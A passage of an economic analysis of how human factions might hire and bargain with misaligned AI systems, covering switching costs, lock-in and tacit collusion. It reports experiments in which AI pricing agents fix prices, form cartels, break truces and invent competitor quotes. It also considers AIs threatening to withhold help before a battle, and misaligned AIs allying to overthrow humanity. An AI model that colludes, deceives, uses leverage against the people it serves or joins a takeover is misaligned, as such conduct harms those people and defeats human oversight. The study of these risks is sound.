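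That ratio depends on a guess about the size of the market, including customers who don't use OpenRouter. Lisk assumed the market was twice the site's traffic. The ratio hardly changed at one and a half times the traffic, but it became unstable at two and a half times, and at three times the model gave impossible results. The finding that open and closed models compete only weakly fits Demirer and colleagues' evidence, but the figure of 15 is less certain. If a faction's tastes were similar to those of OpenRouter's customers, a new open model would put pressure on the prices of other open models but have little effect on the price of a closed one.

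Most firms also rely on a single model. In the Azure data, the share that used more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models gave more than 90% of their work to one of them, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. The data can't show whether firms stayed with one model because it suited them best or because switching was expensive or difficult. Azure also offered only some of the models on the market, mostly OpenAI's. Still, a faction that counts its suppliers by its accounts with AI companies may overestimate how many it has.

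A faction that needs one particular skill may have only two or three AIs to choose from, even when dozens are on sale. Market concentration is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 when there is one seller and 2,000 when five share the market equally. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a preprint by a single author, estimates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. These numbers are rough, because Du had no sales figures and inferred the shares from indirect evidence. Within single uses such as programming, health and marketing, Demirer and colleagues put the index at 3,000 to 5,000 on OpenRouter, about what two or three equal sellers would produce. For translation it was close to 8,000.

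### Why falling prices don't prove falling margins

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Prices also fall when a product becomes cheaper to make, so this drop doesn't show that competition has removed most of the sellers' profit. Suppose a million tokens cost a developer $5 to produce and sell for $10. If the cost later falls to 10 cents and the price to $1, customers pay 90% less while the developer's margin rises from 50% of the price to 90%.

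Du's figures suggest that lower costs account for much of the fall in prices. Du attributes nearly all of the drop in cost to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper chips. Du also estimates that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.5 years for mid-range ones, but followed no clear trend for the most expensive models. These estimates are weak because the trend lines explain only 19% of the variation for cheap models and 31% for mid-range ones. Du also grouped models partly by price, so a top model that became cheap would leave the expensive group, which could make that group's prices look steadier than they were.

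Du argues that the high prices of models like o1 came from market power. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek then offered its R1 model for $0.55. Du reasons that nobody could profitably sell such a model at that price if it were expensive to run. But Du assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at $0.55 and that OpenAI could have run o1 as cheaply as DeepSeek ran R1. DeepSeek's entry gave customers a much cheaper alternative, but it is weaker evidence of how much profit OpenAI had been making on o1.

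Economists can sometimes estimate a seller's margin from how customers respond to its prices. If a seller sets its price to earn the most profit today, its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the percentage of customers it would lose by raising the price 1%. Lisk estimates that percentage at about 0.78, which implies a margin of 128%. This is impossible unless production costs are negative. Either the estimate is too low, or the developers charge less than they could in order to win customers they hope to keep. Lisk considers both possibilities, and in either case the formula can't be used to find the margin.

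Big Technology quotes the investor Gavin Baker on a world in which two or three dominant developers earn "90% inference margins", meaning that running a model would cost only a tenth of what customers pay for it. Baker was describing a future he thinks would be bad for the rest of the industry, and no developer has disclosed the figure as its margin. The figure also excludes training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

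Even a reliable figure would measure the developer's profit, which a misaligned AI bargaining for itself doesn't receive. Such an AI also doesn't have to recover the cost of its training. The prices businesses pay are better evidence of how much customers value having one model instead of another, and they suggest that models with nearly equal scores can still be far from interchangeable.

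## What does it cost a faction to change its AI supplier?

Some of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data may have stuck to one model because switching was too much trouble. In economics, a switching cost is the money, time or performance a buyer loses by changing supplier. Bertrand's result assumes this cost is zero.

Suppose the government has worked with A for six months and B now offers the same help for less. Engineers would have to rebuild every connection between the AI and the government's databases, radios and drones. B would start without A's memory of the government's affairs, such as which officers have wavered and which supply routes have failed. Staff have learned how to word requests to A and which of its answers need checking, and they would have to learn this again for B. Security officials would have to approve B before it saw anything secret. The government would also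 have to find out whether B could be trusted, which is harder than testing its abilities, because an AI that planned a betrayal would behave well while people were watching.

The government would also be weaker while it changed suppliers. If the decisive battle came when it had no working AI and the opposition did, its chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss worth 40. If the chance of a battle during the change is one in ten, the expected loss is 4. On the eve of the battle, a government that started to switch would be certain to lose the full 40, so A can charge up to 40, as if B didn't exist.

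### Cheap at first, expensive later

The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer, whose *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) briefly surveys the subject, analysed markets with switching costs using a two-period model. Buyers choose a supplier in the first period and can change in the second at a cost. To apply this to the election, suppose A and B are identical, each must be paid at least 5 per period to help a faction, and changing from one to the other costs the faction 12. Suppose also that a payment in the second period is worth as much as the same payment in the first.

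In the second period, if the government already uses A, B can offer to work for 5, but taking that offer would cost the government 17 in all. A can therefore charge 17 and earn a rent of 12.

In the first period, both AIs know that the one the government hires will earn this 12 later. Each is willing to lose up to 12 now to get the job, so they bid the price down to 5 − 12 = −7, which means the winner does the work and pays the government 7. The government then pays 17 in the second period, but the first-period discount offsets that high price. The two prices add up to 10, which only covers the AI's reservation price for two periods.

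This depends on the AI being able to pay for the job. A misaligned AI may own nothing, and a wary faction might refuse a gift from an AI so eager to get into its networks. In either case, the first price can't fall below 0. The second price is still 17, so the government pays 17 instead of 10 and the AI keeps a rent of 7.

If the supplier's reservation price is *c* and the faction's switching cost is *s*, the two prices are *c* − *s* and *c* + *s*. If the first price can't go below 0, the supplier earns a rent of *s* − *c* when *s* is larger than *c*, and no rent otherwise.

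| Switching cost | First price if the AI can pay to be hired | Second price | Rent if the first price stops at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | −2 | 12 | 2 |
| 12 | −7 | 17 | 7 |
| 30 | −25 | 35 | 25 |

A ban on gifts costs the government more in a longer contest. With three periods, A still charges 17 in the last. In the middle period, B would like to pay the government to switch, because B could then charge 17 in the last period. The ban keeps B's price from going below 0, so A can charge 12, the government's cost of switching, and earn another 7. Total rent rises to 14. Without the ban, B would offer −7, and A could charge only 5 in the middle period. The three prices would then total 15, leaving no rent.

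A short contest has the opposite effect, because an AI that expects a quick victory has little reason to bid low at the start. If fighting has only an even chance of lasting into a second period, the future rent of 12 is worth 6 on average, and the AIs will bid no lower than −1.

A faction therefore has to make the AIs compete before it depends on one of them. At the start, A and B are equally good, and either would accept 5 per period for the whole contest. Six months later, A has no reason to offer that price. The faction could ask A to commit to it in advance, but an AI that can't hold property is hard to punish for breaking a contract, and A could demand more just before a battle. It may be easier to ask for things that reduce dependence, such as a written record of everything the AI has learned, kept on the faction's own computers. An AI competing for the job would find this hard to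 refuse.

### Do switching costs raise prices overall?

In the two-period example, switching costs change when the government pays, but they raise the total it pays only if the first-period price can't fall far enough. Farrell and Klemperer's 2007 survey, *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, finds that competition for customers who will later be tied to a seller can adequately replace ordinary competition, and is sometimes fiercer.

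Competition can be fiercer when a buyer must choose one supplier for a long time, because the buyer then cares less about small differences between suppliers. Suppose the government needs hacking this month and propaganda next month, and AIs A and B will each work for as little as 5 a month. A's hacking is worth 5 more than B's, and B's propaganda is worth 5 more than A's. If the government can switch freely, it hires the better AI each month for just under 10, and pays about 20 in total. If it must choose one AI for both months, A and B are equally good overall, so they bid the price for the two months down to 10. The government saves about 10 but gets help worth 5 less in one of the months, so it ends up about 5 better off.

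Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs more often soften competition and favour established sellers. These costs discourage sellers from going after each other's customers. If the government depends on A and the opposition on B in the last period of the election, each AI can charge 17 and earn 12. A could win over the opposition only by charging less than its own cost of 5, so it doesn't try. The combined rent of 24 is about a third of what a lone AI would earn from selling one fixed package to each side. Adding more AIs would not reduce this rent, because a newcomer would also lose money below 5.

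Farrell and Klemperer also consider the case where sellers must charge old and new customers the same price. Suppose the government depends on A, the opposition depends on nobody, and each AI must quote both sides the same price. A goes first and asks 29. If B asks slightly less, it wins only the opposition and earns a rent of almost 24. To win the government as well, B would have to ask less than 17, which would earn it almost 12 from each side, or almost 24 in total. B therefore has no reason to compete for the government. A earns 24 and the opposition pays almost 29, whereas if the AIs could quote each side a separate price, A would earn 12 and the opposition would pay 5.

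An AI that deals in secret can easily offer each faction different terms. This would be harder if its price were public, or if a faction would leave on learning that its enemy paid less. Public terms could therefore make AI help more expensive once one side has become dependent.

### A supplier that gave notice

Cursor is a program for writing code with help from AI models made by several companies. SpaceX, which also makes the competing Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.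 OpenAI gave eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models during that time.

Cursor's immediate loss looked small. Michael Truell, one of its founders, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Truell had reason to play down the damage, but Cursor already offered models from Anthropic and others.

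Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts with OpenAI or another company that hosts its models. OpenAI's help page warned that this would work only for chat and for agents running on the developer's own machine. It wouldn't cover autocomplete, Cursor's automatic choice of model, agents running in the cloud or scheduled tasks. The features that worked most independently of the developer were the hardest to keep. A faction that had let an AI run its networks would depend on features like these.

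OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement that kept its models in the program, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal also gave developers using Grok Build access to Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and placed stronger protections on how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If both guesses are right, a break would have hurt both supplier and buyer, so neither could press the other very hard for better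 terms.

The contract gave Cursor eleven weeks to prepare, but its ownership clause also let OpenAI withdraw. If a rebel coalition changed leaders during a war, an AI with a similar clause could reopen the bargain at a very bad time for the coalition.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The US Defense Department provides a better test of switching costs in wartime. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools American agencies used for classified work. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Officials more often apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile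 governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement.

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Emil Michael, who is in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved. He said this included everything on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

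MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a different account from people familiar with the matter. They told the BBC that staff had used Claude for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran throughout the dispute, until the week before the department announced that it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly, and that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Both accounts could be true if Claude had left Maven but remained in other systems. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department confirmed, after an appeal court ruled in its favour on 25 September, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.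 The change therefore took at least seven months instead of six.

Michael said that users on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, so this is weak evidence that the replacements were as good. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously complained that four hours of work on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The gap is largely due to the platform's restrictions, which kept staff from building agents or connecting a model to their email, but a new model used under such restrictions is worth less than its test scores suggest.

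Anthropic was the incumbent supplier but didn't get the terms it wanted. In the two-period model, an incumbent can demand concessions only up to the buyer's switching cost. Either the department's leaders thought Anthropic's limits would do more harm than seven months of disruption, or they also wanted to punish the company, as Anthropic alleged in court. Several capable rivals were ready to take over, and the department could afford to run old and new systems side by side.

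Claude also kept working during the change, which helped. An AI bargaining for itself might stop when it learned that a faction was replacing it, or threaten to stop unless the faction gave it more. The faction would want to prepare the change in secret, but it would be hard to hide this from an AI that reads its messages and plans its operations.

### What could make switching cheaper?

Part of the 12 in the example is the cost of rewriting software, which a shared request format can reduce. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program can sometimes switch models with a new address and password. Routing services such as OpenRouter go further by connecting a program to many models through one connection. But according to OpenAI's help page, such services may not pass on some model-specific settings.

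A faction that uses a routing service also comes to depend on that service as a supplier. Many developers chose Cursor because it was neutral between AI companies, and then a rival of those companies bought it. A faction would have to trust the routing service's owner not to read its messages or sell the service to the enemy, so it might prefer to run the routing software itself.

A common format doesn't give a new AI what the old one has learned. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter about the Cursor dispute, lists what has to survive the loss of a provider: the user's prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. If a faction keeps these in its own files, the new AI can start from the old one's notes. The market may be moving away from this kind of portability, though. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (IDC,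 2026) predicts that models and the software around them will become more tightly integrated.

AI agents could do much of the work of moving a faction from A to B. They could rewrite the connections, convert A's records into a form B can use, and compare both AIs' answers on the same past tasks. The faction would have to decide which AI to trust with this work. A has a reason to do it badly, while B would see all of the faction's secrets before anyone had finished checking B. If B did the work for free, it would be giving the faction a reason to switch even though it has no money to offer.

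These tools could eliminate the AI's rent without removing the whole switching cost. In the two-period example, cutting that cost from 12 to 5 would reduce the rent from 7 to 0, even if the first price still couldn't go below 0. But software can do little to hurry the people who approve a new system for secret work, and it can't quickly give a new AI a record of loyalty.

A faction can start building that record by giving B some of the work from the beginning. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. Keeping two suppliers ready costs money. In the three-period example with no gifts, a government that depends on A pays 0, 12 and 17, or 29 in all. If it instead spends 12 at the start to set up B, it can hire either AI for 5 in each period and pays 27 in all, not counting the cost of keeping B in practice. That saves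 only 2, but setting up B in peacetime might cost much less than 12. The government would also already have a replacement if A stopped work during a battle.

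## Would rival AI systems undercut one another?

Bertrand's result assumes that each AI names its price only once. But a war can last for years, and the factions may come back for more help every month. An AI that expects its rival to answer a price cut with another may prefer to keep its price where it is.

### How patience can hold up the price

Suppose the earlier figures apply to each month of help. A and B each earn 35 a month while both ask 40, and A can earn almost 70 this month by asking slightly less. If it does, B asks 5 from then on, and neither earns rent again.

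Whether the cut is worth it depends on *δ*, the weight A puts on next month's rent compared with this month's. If A holds its price, its rent is worth

35 + 35*δ* + 35*δ*² + … = 35/(1 − *δ*).

Undercutting is worth 70, all of it now, so holding is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more. If *N* AIs share the business equally, each gets 1/*N* of the total every month by holding, or all of it once by undercutting. The high price can then last if

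*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

That is 0.5 for two AIs, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Economists call this tacit collusion because mutual expectations keep the price up without an agreement.

*δ* depends on both the AI's patience and the chance that there will be a next month. An AI that cares about next month as much as this one, but sees a 40% chance that the war will end first, has a *δ* of 0.6. That is high enough to keep the price up with two AIs but not with three. If everyone knows which month will be the last, then in theory the price can't stay up at all. Every AI has reason to undercut in the last month, so none has anything to lose by undercutting in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

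If a single battle will decide the contest, undercutting is more attractive because there are no later months in which to lose income. Even in a longer war, one order may be much larger than the others. If this month's help is worth nine times a normal month's, A gains 315 by undercutting now and loses 35 a month afterwards, so A will refrain only if *δ* is at least 0.9. The factions could exploit this by buying a year's help in one order.

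Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive. B would notice at once if it lost the opposition's business, but it might not know whether A had cut its price or the opposition had run out of money. If B needed three months to be sure, A could earn 70 in each month, and *δ* would have to be at least 0.79 to deter A from cheating.

Two patient AIs could keep the price at 40, but a price of 5 every month is also an equilibrium, and so is almost any price in between. The theory shows when AIs could avoid undercutting each other, but only experiments can show whether they do.

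### What people do in the laboratory

In *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (2000), Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy asked people to name a whole number between 2 and 100. Whoever named the lowest number won that amount, and tied players split it, so in equilibrium everyone names 2. Players faced new rivals each round, which kept them from developing a tacit agreement to name high numbers. Groups of three or four got close to 2 after some practice, but pairs stayed well above 2.

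Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, had fixed groups of people repeatedly choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's model. Some pairs held back output to keep the price up. Groups of three produced about what Cournot predicted, while groups of four or five never colluded, and some came close to the fully competitive output. If AIs behaved like these people, a faction would need a third or fourth supplier to get the competitive price that Bertrand's model predicts with two.

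### AI agents that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices for two competing firms. They claim to be the first to have tested this, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Each model saw past prices and its own sales, but not how demand worked. It could not talk to its rival, and nobody told it that the rival was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention holding back or punishing a price cut.

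Prices soon rose well above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a single owner of both would have. Prices and profits were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could sell more units.

Reasoning about avoiding price wars partly caused the models' high prices. Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the model continue. It then set substantially higher prices. The models also tended to respond to a low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, much as the theory requires. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

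Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether patience and the number of sellers matter as the theory predicts. Each agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and was told how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
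| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience and the number of sellers had the predicted effects, except that three agents kept the price further above the competitive level than two did. Groups of three people, by contrast, had competed. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the markup (21%), because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. But when one agent had less data on its rival's past prices, the markup fell to 7%.

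Sellers of different sizes may not limit their output equally. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms of different sizes and chose how much each produced. The bigger firms produced less than they would have in equilibrium, which raised the price, while the smallest produced more and profited from the higher price.

### What happens when the goods are identical?

The products in Fish and colleagues' market differed slightly, so a price cut won only some of the rival's customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) made the products identical. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. The seller with the lowest price gets all the business, and sellers tied at that price split it. Most of the sellers choose from a list of 21 prices, so when there are two sellers, any price up to 0.126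 counts as competitive.

The experiments used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in two main set-ups. In the first, the agent names a price every round after reading the record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. In the second, it decides only every 25 or 50 rounds, by assigning a probability to each price on a list. It reads a summary of its own results but doesn't see its rival's prices.

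| Who sets the prices | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Two agents that read the full record | 15% |
| Two agents that read a summary | 95% |
| One agent that reads a summary, one standard learning algorithm | 72–84% |

In the election, where A and B compete over a surplus of 70, the same shares would leave the two AIs with about 60 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. These amounts come from the same underlying model, yet they span nearly the whole range between a lone AI's rent and Bertrand's result.

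The instructions don't explain the gap, because the agents that decided every 50 rounds cut their prices to the competitive range despite having the same profit-seeking instructions as those that read the full record. To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues took a market with slightly different products and changed the set-up piece by piece. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the markup, and so did replacing the record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Each figure averages only five runs, some of which varied widely.

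The agents' notes support this. The agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they could see the full record and the rival's prices, but in 3–6% when they had a summary and no rival prices. An agent that thinks mainly about which of its own prices sold has little to make it worry about starting a price war.

A faction therefore has some reason to keep each AI's offers secret from the others, but secrecy didn't always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that read the full record with another that read a summary and decided every round. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, both settled near the 0.36 maximum. When it couldn't, it worked out from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and the price averaged about 0.26.

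Adding sellers had no consistent effect either. Three agents that read the full record kept the price at about 0.26, and four such agents kept it at 0.36. Three-seller markets that combined both kinds of agent became competitive or nearly so. Each result comes from a single run, so these outcomes are possible, but it is unclear how often they would occur.

Standard learning algorithms, which try out prices and shift towards those that have been most profitable, mostly competed. Bichler and colleagues matched seven of them in every possible pair for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairs without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended up in the competitive range. UCB kept the price near the maximum when it played against itself. PPO, another of the seven, usually ended up competing even though it is designed to maximise its total reward over time, so aiming for long-term reward isn't enough to keep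 prices high.

But when neither seller used information about its rival's prices, a typical pair of algorithms needed about 600,000 rounds to settle in the competitive range, while the language models could establish a high price within 300. No war will involve 600,000 rounds of bidding, so the language models' behaviour is more relevant.

One persistent undercutter can still bring down a high price. An algorithm called coin betting, which used its rival's prices to set its own, competed against a language model that read the full record. Coin betting priced one or two steps below the model and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the model dropped its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. A faction might get most of the benefit of competition if just one AI supplier never learns to stop undercutting.

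### Cartels among vending machines

The pricing agents above could signal only through their prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, gives models more freedom by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

Several rival AI systems have formed cartels. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, but less often. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the same report.

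The cartels didn't always hold. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and emailed one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

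Opus 5 also made up quotes from competitors when it bargained with suppliers, so a faction would be unwise to trust an AI's claims about what the enemy has offered.

Models propose such schemes in auctions too. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, DeepSeek R1 suggested that sellers with a cost of $65 should all ask at least $66. Communication clearly helps models set up a cartel, but the vending tests suggest that it gives them little reason to stick to it.

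### What can tests with assigned goals show?

In all these experiments, somebody gave the model its goal. They are good evidence that current models can keep a price up without talking, and can organise a cartel when they are able to talk. They are much weaker evidence of what an AI with its own aims would do. Such an AI might care more about who wins the war than about the price, see the other AIs as allies, or want a chance to take power later, and no pricing experiment gives its agents any of these motives.

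*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closer to the question by removing the goal partway through. In one of its pilots, five AI sellers who could chat with one another traded with five AI buyers for 20 simulated hours, while a chief executive pressed the sellers to raise margins. Each session then continued for ten more hours in four versions. The pressure continued in the first, stopped without notice in the second, and stopped with an announcement in the third. In the fourth, the sellers also lost their memories and their chat.

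In every version, the price stayed exactly where it had been. This looks more like habit than a goal of keeping prices high for its own sake. The sellers without memories read the public record of trades and copied the last price. Only one of the five sessions was clearly above the competitive price of $90 when the versions split, at about $97, and the low prices in the other four were just as stable.

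If a faction replaced its AI, the new one might therefore demand as much as the old one had, if it could find out how much that was. It could even demand more. In the other pilot, two firms run by GPT-6-Luna colluded in three of five markets, and the fresh firms that later replaced a colluding one opened with prices above the monopoly price.

### Do AIs that want the same thing compete at all?

Suppose A gives B's rent a weight *λ* relative to its own, ranging from 0, where A is selfish, as assumed so far, to 1, where A doesn't care which of them gets paid. When both ask 40, the outcome is worth 35 + 35*λ* to A. If A undercuts slightly, it gets almost 70 and B gets nothing. Undercutting is better by about 35(1 − *λ*), so in a single round A undercuts B unless *λ* is exactly 1, even if it cares about B almost as much as about itself.

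Repetition changes this. Holding the price is now worth 35(1 + *λ*)/(1 − *δ*), while undercutting is still worth 70, so two AIs can keep the price up if

*δ* ≥ (1 − *λ*)/2.

With *N* AIs that all care about one another in this way, the condition is *δ* ≥ (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − *λ*).

| AIs | Patience needed if *λ* = 0 | if *λ* = 0.5 | if *λ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
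| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

At a *λ* of 0.9, a 9% chance of another round is enough for ten AIs to be able to keep the price up. A faction therefore gains little from adding suppliers with largely shared aims, unless it faces a single decisive contest. Even then, the gain depends heavily on how small a price cut can be. If prices can change only by whole units, two selfish AIs might stop cutting at 7, but two with a *λ* of 0.9 might stop at 25, because a further cut would take too much from the other AI.

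The value of *λ* would depend partly on what the factions offer in return for help. If A and B both want a law that lets AI systems own property, each benefits from the law whichever of them bargained for it. Neither gains by offering to help without getting the law, so they behave as if *λ* were 1 when bargaining over it, much like the World Bank and the Western donors who wanted the same reforms. But if each AI wants computing time for its own tasks, B can't use what A receives, so a faction that offers computing time instead of laws may get more competition from the same two AIs.

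Even exact copies of a model can be rivals if each wants something for itself. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V had the same aim, but they were rivals because each wanted Milan for himself. Two copies that each want to keep themselves running would be in the same position, while two copies that want more forests in the world would share a goal.

Firms with shared owners offer a rough human comparison. An investment fund that holds large stakes in two airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other, so managers who serve the fund's interests would put some weight on their rival's profit. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, 2018) estimated that shared ownership raised fares by 3 to 7% on the average American route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) disputed this, arguing that the pattern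 came from the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership. Managers also have their own careers and bonuses, which probably keeps the weight they put on a rival's profit, *λ*, well below 1. Copies of an AI that cared only about the state of the world would have no such personal interests to divide them.

### Copies that expect each other to choose alike

Two selfish copies facing the same choice might also keep the price up, because each may expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The argument for undercutting assumes that A takes B's price as fixed. If A instead expects B to choose the same price it does, it would compare both asking 40, which earns each of them 35, with both asking 39, which earns each of them 34, and choose 40.

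Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some think an agent should consider only what its choice causes. On that view, A can't change B's offer, which is already sealed, so A earns more by asking slightly less than B, whatever B asked. Others think A should treat its own choice as evidence about B's, or as the output of a procedure that both are running. How an advanced AI would reason about this is unknown.

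Even on the second view, the copies must be very alike to keep the price at 40. Suppose A believes that B will ask the same price as A with probability *ρ*, and will otherwise ask 40. If A asks 39, it earns 34 if B also asks 39 and 68 if B asks 40, which averages 34(2 − *ρ*). If A asks 40, it earns 35. Asking 40 is therefore better only if *ρ* is above about 0.97. If A can ask 39.9 instead of 39, *ρ* must be above about 0.997.

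Copies in different situations may fall well short of that. In Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, the competing agents used the same model but had different information, and one repeatedly priced just below the other. In the election, A would have spent months working for the government and B for the opposition, with different instructions and different secrets. A faction could add to these differences by wording its request to each AI differently. A very capable AI might still set such differences aside and choose a single policy that it expects every copy to follow, which would make the high price much safer. The existing experiments provide little evidence on this. Fish and colleagues' agents, for instance, did not know that their rivals were computers, so they had no reason to think of them as copies.

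### Would the AIs side with each other or with humans?

AI systems that agree to keep their price high have formed a limited kind of alliance. Some people who write about AI risk expect misaligned AIs to go further and combine against humans. If they did, a faction that tried to play them off against each other would fail.

One argument that rival AIs would not undercut one another is that they could bargain with each other more easily than with anyone else, so they could cooperate without liking each other. They may be able to exchange and check detailed proposals in seconds, while a human leader needs days to consider one. A general who offers one AI a secret deal to betray another may find that the first has already used the offer to get better terms from the second. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's code or build a successor that serves the aims of both, which humans could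 not do.

Lukas Finnveden took the opposing view, arguing that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He made this argument in the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. That post reproduces a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over the world, with comments by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers.

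The commenter GideonF replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. Three AIs that took over together might get a third of the future each, whereas humanity could offer one of them 80% for defeating the other two. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, the AI should take the human offer as long as it thought humans were at least 42% as likely as the other AIs to keep their word.

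Thane Ruthenis, who argues that misaligned AIs would ally against humans, objected that people can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce it or check that it was sound. The AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Asking the AI for tools to verify the deal wouldn't help, he wrote, because it would build the tools to deceive them. But this objection addresses whether humans should accept such a deal. An AI planning to cheat them afterwards would have even more reason to offer one, and its alliance with the other AIs would still break.

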